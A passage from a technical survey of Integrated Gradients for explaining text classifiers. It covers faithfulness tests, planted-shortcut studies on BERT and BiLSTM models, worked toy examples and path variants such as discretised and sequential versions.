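- **Collections:** how the texts were chosen, whether the study sums or averages, signed or absolute, with each word's count, the minimum count and the intervals.
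- **Models:** how many training runs each model had and how much the scores varied between them.

For a single short text, the statement can be brief. The following details are enough for the running example. The text has four one-word tokens, and the scores explain the toy model's logit for "positive". The all-zero baseline has an output of 0. One step is exact because the logit is linear. The signed sums are −2, 0, 5 and 1, the L1 divisor is 8, and the predicted probability is 0.982.

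## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

A full record of settings lets other people repeat a calculation, but it doesn't establish whether they should believe the result. A small completeness gap is evidence that the program computed the integral accurately. Faithfulness is a separate property, which is whether the scores reflect what the model used. Plausibility is whether the scores look right to a person. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

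Faithfulness and plausibility can easily conflict. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites earlier work reporting that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB can learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful display of such a review would shade the rating and leave the words of praise and complaint pale. Many readers would think the display was broken, and they might prefer one that shaded "superb", even though it would hide the model's fault.

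Asking people which display they prefer therefore tests plausibility. Sanyal and Ren showed annotators 50 sentences from each of two datasets, with the model's label and the highlights from three methods, including their own, and asked which highlights best justified the prediction. They concluded that people found their method's explanations trustworthy. But the annotators saw only the sentence, the label and the highlights, so they could not have known what the model had used. *ERASER* (2019) is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. It measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness, and describes measuring faithfulness as a topic that needs more research.

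Completeness cannot replace a faithfulness test. Sarpong and Commey point out that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a check that any method with the completeness property passes trivially. A program that assigned the whole change to the first word of every review would pass with a gap of zero.

### Removing words and keeping words

The usual faithfulness tests remove the highest-scoring words, or everything else, and run the model again. *ERASER* introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and many studies of sentiment add a third measure called log-odds. Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x. For one text and a chosen percentage of top-scoring words, the measures are:

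Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top words)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(top words only)

Log-odds = log [p(x with the top words masked) / p(x)]

Studies average each measure over many texts. Good scores should produce high comprehensiveness, low sufficiency and strongly negative log-odds. Despite its name, the log-odds formula compares two probabilities, not the odds p / (1 − p). Sanyal and Ren print the comprehensiveness formula with its two terms reversed, but they treat higher values as better, which fits the order given here.

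In "dull plot superb acting", the top 25% is a single word. The results depend on which word a method ranks first:

| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.713 | −0.011 | −1.295 |
| acting | 0.029 | 0.251 | −0.030 |
| plot | 0 | 0.482 | 0 |
| dull | −0.016 | 0.863 | 0.016 |

Integrated Gradients ranks "superb" first and gets the best result on all three measures. Its sufficiency score is slightly negative because the model is more confident when given only "superb" than when given the whole review. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the first two measures differ because one tests for "necessary" evidence and the other for "nearly sufficient" evidence.

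The test can fail when words are redundant. In "warm funny but slow", Integrated Gradients ranks "funny" first, but deleting it leaves the logit at 1 because "warm" is enough to reach the ceiling. Removing one word therefore gives a comprehensiveness of 0. Removing both "funny" and "warm" leaves only the 0.4 of praise in the embedding of "but". The logit falls to 4 × 0.4 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.4 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.198, so comprehensiveness is 0.533. This difference is a reason to test several percentages, as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) does with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Sanyal and Ren's main results use only the top 20%, as do Enguehard's.

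These measures test only how the scores rank the words, so they can't show that a score of 2 is more accurate than a score of 0. In the same review, gradient times input scores "warm" and "funny" at 0, but they still rank highest because the other two scores are negative. The test therefore removes the same two words as for Integrated Gradients, and comprehensiveness is again 0.533.

### Texts that nobody would write

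Deleting "superb" leaves "dull plot acting", which someone could have written in a hurry. Keeping only the top-scoring 20% of the words in a film review leaves scattered words unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the text is strange rather than because evidence was lost. Huang and Chan report the objection that the model's response to a mutilated text is unlikely to follow the reasoning it applied to the original sentence. When the percentage is low, this problem affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, because sufficiency discards most of the text.

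Madsen and colleagues include this objection in their definition of faithfulness. They consider an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the changed inputs. They argue that gradient methods fail the first condition because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of the large changes that people make, and that perturbation methods, which replace or remove words, fail the second.

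It is useful to specify which changes to the text the scores should predict. By completeness, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the exact difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. They therefore predict the effect of replacing the whole text with the baseline, so the criticism of gradient methods is too broad for Integrated Gradients. However, a word's score need not predict the effect of removing that word alone.

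One answer to the objection is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, as *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* did. The altered texts then resemble the training data, but the test uses a different model from the one to be explained.

The choice of replacement for removed words also affects the test. Replacing words with the mask token may favour attributions that use the mask token as their baseline. Enguehard found that Integrated Gradients did much better on the three measures with a mask baseline than with padding, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues found the mask baseline worst in their own removal tests. The models and tasks differed, so neither result refutes the other. Removal tests alone are unlikely to settle the question, because nobody knows which words the model used.

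### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, avoids this problem by deciding in advance what the model will use. Its opening example shows why a known answer is needed. For one SST-2 sentence and one BERT model, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by gradient size, the lowest by gradient times input, and one in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to famous names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

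Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and used them to build three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | Which of two invented tokens is present |
| Token in context | Which of the two is present, but only if a third invented token is present too |
| Ordered pair | Which of two invented tokens comes first |

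They made each synthetic example by drawing a real text at random, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single invented tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not treat every text with an invented token as a special case.

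They did this for SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are labelled "toxic". They trained a BiLSTM and a BERT model on each version, then checked that the models relied on the shortcuts. Every model scored at least 99.7% on test sets in which every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

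A faithful method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. Precision is the share of the top places that they occupy, counting one place for the single token and two for the other shortcuts. These are the results for BERT, with 100 interpolation steps for Integrated Gradients (IG) and the logit as its output:

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
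|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
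| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The gradient norm is the length of a token's gradient vector. LIME masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the predictions. The LIME row above uses 3,000 copies per text, with the unknown token as the mask.

The padding baseline's 0.79 in the first column was the best Integrated Gradients result for that shortcut, but it would be misleading by itself because the baseline's precision was only 0.28 for the same kind of shortcut in IMDB and 0.14 for ordered pairs in SST-2. The mask baseline was the most reliable of the three, but on IMDB's context shortcut a reader would have to go down to the 110th-ranked token on average to find both planted tokens, compared with the second for the gradient norm.

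Explaining the probability instead of the logit made the mask baseline worse in all nine cases. On single-token SST-2, its precision fell from 0.71 to 0.48. This agrees with the earlier argument for explaining logits when a classifier is confident, since a model with a perfect shortcut is surely confident.

The BiLSTM reversed much of the ranking:

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | Average of all nine |
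|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| IG, unknown-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| IG, padding baseline | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Here the zero baseline did best on average, and the gradient norm typically found one token of a pair and missed the other. A recommendation based on one kind of network can therefore be wrong for another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

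### A suspicious match in the zero-baseline results

For BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has the same precision as gradient times input in all nine columns. Switching from the logit to the probability doesn't change any of these figures. Bastings and colleagues conclude that one step from zero is as good as a hundred or a thousand. The exact match is surprising in a network as nonlinear as BERT.

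The layer-normalisation trap described earlier would produce this result. The gradient then keeps its direction along nearly all of the line and changes only in length, so every step ranks the tokens in almost the same way. The contributions from each token's coordinates also nearly cancel when summed, which can make the sign of its score unreliable. The gradient norm avoids this cancellation because it sums squares, which are never negative.

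The published ranks fit this explanation. On single-token SST-2, the zero baseline ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's average rank was 16. In the other 71% it must have averaged about 22nd, which is close to last in texts of around 20 tokens. The token's score seems to have been either the highest or among the lowest, which is what a large score with an unreliable sign would produce. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A completeness check would be a good start, because in the trap the scores fail to account for most of the change in output. If the explanation is right, the 29% figure depends more on where the program interpolated than on the method.

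### What the planted tokens leave open

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output, and their evidence for that use is strong. But a norm has no sign, so signed scores are still needed to see how praise and complaint offset each other.

The results come from one training run per model, and all the texts are in English and have one of two labels. Planted tokens are also unusually easy to identify, since one or two of them fully determine the label. In an ordinary review, the evidence is spread over many words, and precision on planted tokens doesn't measure whether each of those words gets the right share of the attribution.

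The protocol is nevertheless easy to repeat on a new classifier. A developer can add synthetic examples to the training data, train a second copy of the model, confirm that it uses the shortcut, and compare several baselines on it before choosing one. The extra training run takes little compute for a DistilBERT model.

### Whether more steps make the scores more faithful

In the planted-shortcut study, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For the BiLSTM, all the differences were within 3%. For BERT with a mask baseline and the logit as output, precision never rose by more than 0.02. The clearest exception was the context shortcut with the probability as output, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. The sigmoid concentrates much of the change in output in a short stretch of the line between the baseline and the input,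 which leaves more approximation error for extra steps to reduce.

Enguehard measured accuracy and faithfulness side by side, for BERT on SST-2 with a mask baseline:

| Steps | Completeness gap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.304 | 0.345 | 0.352 | −0.981 |
| 10 per word (about 250) | 0.066 | 0.351 | 0.352 | −0.998 |
| 250 | 0.055 | 0.352 | 0.355 | −0.999 |

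Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 shrank the gap by 82%, while comprehensiveness improved by 2% and sufficiency became very slightly worse. Sanyal and Ren found a similar pattern when they added points to the path of their own variant. The gap fell from 4.9% to 1.9%, and log-odds weakened from −1.259 to −1.181.

This is partly because these tests use only the words' ranking by score. An error that shrinks every score by 10% widens the gap but doesn't change the ranking. Averages also hide the minority of texts in which Makino and colleagues found narrow gradient peaks, and extra steps may well change the top words for those texts.

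The other reason is that adding steps only brings the computed scores closer to the exact Integrated Gradients scores. If the baseline is poor, or the tester wants to know something the method doesn't measure, even the exact scores will do badly on the test. It makes sense to add steps until the scores settle and then stop. A poor faithfulness result after that is a reason to recheck the output being explained, the baseline or the choice of method.

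### "Not good", worked by hand

A two-word example separates accuracy from agreement with a removal test. Let g be 1 if "good" is present and n be 1 if "not" is present, and suppose that the model's logit for "positive" is

z = 3g − 5gn

"Good" alone has a logit of 3, "not" alone has 0, and "not good" has 3 − 5 = −2. With a baseline of zero for both words, g and n both equal α along the line. The gradient for g is 3 − 5n = 3 − 5α, which averages 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The gradient for n is −5g = −5α, which averages −2.5.

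| Word | Integrated Gradients | Change in logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| good | +0.5 | +2 |
| not | −2.5 | +5 |
| Both | −2 | +2 |

Removing "good" raises the logit from −2 to 0, because "not" has nothing left to reverse. The score of +0.5 for "good" would lead a reader to expect a drop of 0.5, even though the integral is exact and the completeness gap is zero.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The deletion result shows what the model would output if this sentence lacked the word "good". The +0.5 is the word's share of the difference in output between an empty text and this one. It is the average of two effects, because adding "good" to an empty text raises the logit by 3, while adding it after "not" lowers the logit by 2. The two approaches agree on the phrase as a whole, because its scores add up to −2 and deleting both words raises the logit by 2.

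In Madsen and colleagues' terms, these scores predict the effect of deleting the whole text but not the effect of deleting a single word. An editor who wants to know which word to cut would therefore do better to delete words and rerun the model. Integrated Gradients is better for someone who needs a full account of how the output differs from the baseline's.

A removal test would not detect the disagreement. The model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.881, and the Integrated Gradients scores for that class are −0.5 for "good" and +2.5 for "not". Removing "not", the top-scoring word, gives a comprehensiveness of 0.833, whereas removing "good" would give 0.381. Integrated Gradients passes the test because it ranks the better word to remove first, even though the sign of its score for "good" contradicts the effect of deleting that word.

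### Tests on language models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns BERT-type classifiers and LSTMs. Newer tests on models that generate text give conflicting results on whether Integrated Gradients beats chance. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on word prediction and translation. In all twelve settings, removing the tokens Integrated Gradients ranked highest did more damage than removing random tokens, by margins that ranged from modest to large. For the smaller Gemma model on last-word prediction, the average effect on the log-probability measure was −0.69, against −0.42 for random removal.

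Huang and Chan tested sentiment using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. Their procedure removes words at random instead of by rank, then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The sufficiency version keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise sets it to zero, so high-scoring words are more likely to stay. The comprehensiveness version is more likely to remove them. Both metrics are defined so that higher values are better.

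Huang and Chan show on IMDB that an earlier form of this test favoured methods with higher average scores, because those methods keep more words. Random scores kept 80 tokens per text on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18, so random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089. Their correction raises all the scores of a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For instance, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.7.

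With this correction, Integrated Gradients did better than random scores on sufficiency in both models on SST-2 (0.577 against 0.549 in one and 0.451 against 0.317 in the other). It did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness in both (0.304 against 0.312 and 0.435 against 0.466). On IMDB, it did better on sufficiency in both models, but on comprehensiveness it did better in one and worse in the other.

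There are reasons to be cautious about the loss to random scores. Huang and Chan used only 16 interpolation steps, which may be too few for models of this size. The test also requires scores between 0 and 1, so a tester must first convert signed scores, and that conversion can change the result. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that setting embeddings to zero creates unfamiliar inputs. They found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words, and they couldn't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

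One of Huang and Chan's examples is a real counterpart to "not good": the phrase "very little positive" in a long negative review. Their method highlights the whole phrase, while the others tend to pick out "positive" or a neighbouring word and miss the combination that explains the prediction. This is a single example, and Huang and Chan chose it themselves.

Other recent tests leave out Integrated Gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares its own methods with gradient times input, LIME and three others on six language models, but with only seven prompts. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* studies models with some attention layers removed, using LIME and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. Their results can't replace a test of Integrated Gradients, because the rankings in the planted-shortcut study changed so much between two networks.

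*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, also describes consistency tests, which check whether models that behave alike get similar scores and whether scores stay stable under controlled changes to the input. The survey treats high consistency as a sign of faithfulness. Inconsistent scores are a warning, but consistency alone doesn't show that scores are faithful, because a program that gave every word the same score, whatever the model, would also be perfectly consistent.

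## Versions of the method that change the path

Some researchers blame the straight line between baseline and input for the poor results of Integrated Gradients on text, and they have proposed other paths. Sanyal and Ren object that the points along the line don't correspond to words. For example, the point halfway between "superb", at (2, 1), and an all-zero baseline is (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 away from the nearest word in the toy review. The model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients at other points may have little to do with how it handles text.

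Enguehard objects to moving all the words at once because at α = 0.5 every word of the review is a blend, and the resulting sentence may mean something quite different from the original. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from their Llama example that the method can work when the points on the path resemble the model's training data, but that it performs poorly on large language models.

Completeness can't show which path is better, because the attributions add up to the change in output along any smooth path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) concede that no theorem guarantees that their path is faithful, and add that the same is true of the straight line. Experiments are therefore needed to compare them.

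### Discretised: a route close to real words

Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients builds a separate route for each word, working backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. For every word in the vocabulary, find the K nearest words in the embedding space. K was 500 in their main DistilBERT setting.
2. Starting from the input word, choose one of its neighbours as the "anchor".
3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current point and the baseline. Replace every other coordinate with the current point's value, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline. The result is the next point on the route.
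4. Search the anchor's own neighbours for the next anchor, and repeat until the route has m points. The last one is the baseline.

Suppose the current word is "superb", the baseline is zero, m is 10 and the anchor is "fine", whose embedding is (1.5, 1.2). The first coordinate lies between 0 and 2, so it stays. The second lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 replaces it. The next point is (1.5, 0.9), at a distance of 0.3 from "fine".

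There are two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy takes the neighbour that step 3 would move the least. MaxCount takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range, even if the others are far outside it.

The score of coordinate i is then

DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ) / ∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

where xᵏ is the whole text at point k, with each word on its own route. The ordinary formula multiplies every gradient by the same step, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m. Here the steps differ in length and direction.

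Sanyal and Ren force each coordinate to move steadily towards the baseline because they believe that the sum requires it. Enguehard points out that the same sum also approximates the integral along a path that turns back. The rule is still useful because, as Lundstrom and colleagues showed, such a path can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output.

Sanyal and Ren measure how close a path stays to real words with the word-approximation error, the average distance from each point on the path to its nearest word embedding. On SST-2, replacing the straight line with the MaxCount path reduced this error from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, from 0.669 to 0.439 for RoBERTa and from 0.302 to 0.173 for BERT. Most points on the adjusted path still aren't words.

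These are the comprehensiveness results for removing the top 20% of words, with a padding baseline throughout:

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary | Greedy | MaxCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.272 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.182 | 0.319 | 0.296 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.121 |
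| IMDB | BERT | 0.107 | 0.221 | 0.195 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.231 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.133 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.237 |

This version shows clear gains for DistilBERT and BERT. With RoBERTa, it shows almost no gain on two datasets and a loss on IMDB, which is partly why Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their own tests on a RoBERTa model.

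It is less clear that closeness to words caused the gains. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-odds measure for DistilBERT on IMDB was −0.834, compared with −0.446 for the ordinary method and −0.878 for their best version. Random anchors therefore gave about 90% of the improvement without any search for nearby words. A random anchor will often have many coordinates out of range, and after step 3 the point may not be close to any word. Sanyal and Ren also report an average correlation of 0.32 between word-approximation error and log-odds, but they computed each correlation from only three methods, and the correlations ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

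The step count also changes its meaning. In the ordinary method, m affects only the accuracy of the sum. In the discretised version, each extra step adds another anchor, so a different m produces a different route and different exact scores. The completeness gap for DistilBERT on SST-2 even grew with m:

| m | Gap, ordinary | Gap, discretised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
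| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Doubling m until the scores settle therefore doesn't work here. Sanyal and Ren instead hold m at 30 and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds increased the 30 points to 233 and brought the gap below 2%.

### Sequential: one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps the straight line but moves only one word along it. To score word i, it uses a baseline x̄ⁱ that equals the original text except at position i, where the mask token replaces the word:

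SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ dα

Here j indexes the coordinates of the word's embedding. The program repeats the calculation for every word, then sums the results over each word's coordinates and divides by a norm. At each step the network still reads one blended word, but all the others are real.

Completeness now holds for each word separately. The coordinates of word i add up to F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ), the change in output when the mask token replaces that word. The scores of all the words need not add up to the change in output for the whole text. With 50 steps on BERT and SST-2, their sum missed that change by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for the ordinary method. More steps won't remove this gap, because it is not a numerical error.

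If F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ) is the exact score of a word before normalisation, a program can compute it without integrating, though Enguehard doesn't point this out. It can mask each word in turn, run the model and subtract the result from the original output. For a sentence of 25 words, this takes 26 forward passes, whereas 50 interpolation steps per word take 1,250 gradients. The integral adds information only about how the score divides among a word's embedding coordinates. Enguehard's tables compare six methods, but masking one word at a time is not among them.

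The sequential version therefore shares the weakness of one-at-a-time deletion. With zeros in place of the mask token, the scores for the logit of "warm funny but slow" are:

| Word | Ordinary | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.5 | 0 |
| funny | 2.0 | 0 |
| but | −0.5 | −1 |
| slow | −2.0 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | −3 |

Each of the two words of praise scores 0 because the other keeps praise at its maximum, which is the failure that Integrated Gradients was meant to fix.

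In other texts, the sequential scores are more useful. For "not good", they are −2 for "good" and −5 for "not". Unlike the ordinary scores, these match the earlier deletion results.

Enguehard also claims that his method can treat two interchangeable words unequally, but his example doesn't show this. If swapping the words at two positions never changes the output, and both positions contain the same word, masking either one has the same effect, so their scores are equal.

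### The baseline mattered more than the path

Enguehard compared all three versions on the same models, once with a mask baseline and once with padding. These are the comprehensiveness results on SST-2:

| Model | Baseline | Ordinary | Discretised | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
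| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

The discretised version beats the ordinary one when the baseline is padding, as Sanyal and Ren had found, but loses to it when the baseline is the mask token. This also happens on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, and so in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, changing the baseline of the ordinary method raised comprehensiveness by 0.110, while switching to the discretised path raised it by only 0.057 with padding and lowered it by 0.058 with the mask token.

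Enguehard takes this as evidence that gaps between words are not the main problem. At the least, much of the original advantage depended on a weak baseline. In this table, the choice of baseline hardly affects the sequential version, which had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations when used with the mask token.

The sequential version also did better than the ordinary method when both used the same number of gradients. For BERT on SST-2, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.373 with ten steps for each of about 25 words, compared with 0.351 for the ordinary method. With 50 steps per word, the sequential version reached 0.392.

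The test probably favours the sequential version, because it removes the top words and a word's sequential score is the effect of replacing that word alone. In "dull plot superb acting", the top 20% or 25% is a single word. With a zero baseline and the probability as output, the sequential scores equal the comprehensiveness figures worked out earlier for removing each word, so no ranking can do better than the sequential one on this example. In longer texts the test removes several words together, and effects measured one at a time become a poorer guide.

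Aghababaei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Using a zero baseline on four text datasets, they did not find the expected improvement over the ordinary method, except in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. The sequential version took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary one. Long reviews take longer still. Enguehard needed about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews using one Tesla T4 graphics processor, or about 3.6 minutes per review.

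### Uniform: evenly spaced anchors

The discretised route can take many short steps near the input word and then jump a long way to the baseline, and the sum uses a single gradient for the whole jump. For example, the probability of "dull plot superb acting" should rise by 0.482. With gradients at α = 0, 0.8 and 0.9, each applied up to the next point, the sum is 0.825, which is 71% too large. With three evenly spaced gradients, at 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the sum is 0.634, which is 32% too large.

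*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* therefore starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it finds the nearest words, picks an anchor by the Greedy or MaxCount rule, and adjusts the coordinates as before. Each anchor lies near its own section of the line, which keeps the path close to the line. The paper also replaces the padding baseline with the mask token and inserts one round of midpoints.

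On SST-2, the uniform version raised comprehensiveness for DistilBERT to 0.389, from 0.248 for the ordinary method and 0.301 for the discretised one. For BERT, the uniform and discretised versions tied at 0.293. But the ordinary method's SST-2 figures match those in Sanyal and Ren's table, which were calculated with a padding baseline. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the baseline, although Enguehard had already shown how much the baseline matters.

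Setting his results for the ordinary method with a mask baseline beside those for the uniform version gives a different picture:

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary, mask baseline | Uniform, mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.445 | 0.389 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.345 | 0.293 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.534 | 0.365 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.302 | 0.191 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.341 | 0.273 |
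| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.307 | 0.280 |

The straight line does better in every row. The numbers come from separate papers, which used different samples of IMDB and may have differed in other details, so someone should repeat the comparison in one program. Until then, there is no good evidence that the uniform path is better than a straight line from the same baseline.

The uniform version's sums are also inaccurate. Its median completeness gap on the sentiment datasets was between 15% and 31%, lower than the discretised version's 30% to 110% but far above the usual limit of 5%. Sanyal and Ren reported under 5% for their own method on DistilBERT and SST-2, so the two papers may have calculated the percentage differently. With 30 steps, the uniform version took six times as long as the ordinary one, and the discretised version took twice as long. Cutting the uniform version to ten steps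 slightly raised its comprehensiveness for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, from 0.280 to 0.285. This is another sign that m is not an accuracy setting when the path depends on it.

### Newer paths

Much of the recent work on paths comes from research on images. Kim and colleagues split the difference between input and baseline into patterns, ordered by size, and add the largest patterns first. In a photograph these tend to be the main shapes. They also tried this on SST-2 and IMDB, treating a text as a grid of tokens and embedding coordinates. The measure was the insertion score (how well the top features restore the prediction) minus the deletion score (how much of it survives without them):

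| Model and dataset | Ordinary | Strict ordering | Nearly straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.271 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.269 |
| BERT-base, IMDB | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.223 |
| BERT-large, IMDB | 0.162 | 0.175 | 0.164 |

Strict ordering helped only on BERT-large, where gradient times input scored 0.195 and did better than either version. Kim and colleagues conclude that large patterns in embeddings don't generally correspond to broad meaning, and they present their method as one for images.

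*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to determine the path. The method starts from the input and repeatedly changes it so that the network's internal representation moves closer to that of an example from another class, such as a negative review. The end point of this search becomes the baseline. The method was tested mostly on images, and the only text data was a set of questions. The intermediate points still need not correspond to words, and because the path depends on an internal layer, two networks with identical outputs can receive different scores.

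A more promising idea for text, from *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), is to replace each point on the path with a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution starts broad and narrows around the actual input. The attributions add up to the change in the model's average output, so completeness holds for that average. Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on images and tabular data, using 50 steps with ten random samples per step for the images.

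A text version could keep each real word with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 and otherwise show the mask token. Every sampled text would consist of real tokens, with no blends. By a standard result in game theory, each word's exact score would equal its average effect over all orders of adding the words, which is the Shapley-Shubik method. Madsen and colleagues also trained their diffusion model on partly masked texts, so for such a model this path would match the training better than the straight line they chose. It would not help with a classifier trained without mask tokens.

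### Comparing scores and deciding what to pay for

Scores from the discretised and uniform versions are still shares of the change in output for the whole text, so L1 or maximum scaling works as usual once the completeness gap is small. Two sets of scores are comparable only if they use the same m, K, anchor rule and number of midpoint rounds. Adding an unused word to the embedding table could also change the scores by supplying a new anchor, even though the model's output for every existing text stays the same. A comparison between two models therefore includes differences between their embedding tables.

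The raw sequential score for a logit difference is the effect of masking one word in its context, and it can be compared across texts as such. The scores don't add up to the change in output for the whole text, so dividing by that change makes no sense. L1 scaling still works for display, but the sum of the scaled scores no longer shows how far praise and complaint cancel. Scaling is also risky when a review contains redundant praise, because all the raw scores may be close to zero. Users can check convergence by comparing each word's total with its measured masking effect.

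For a BERT-type sentiment classifier, comparing baselines with the ordinary method is a better use of computing time than changing the path. The discretised version is worth testing if the model has no usable mask token and tests with planted shortcuts show that the straight-line path from a padding or zero baseline performs badly. Masking the words one at a time shows what each word contributes given all the others, and it gives the exact sequential scores with far less computation.
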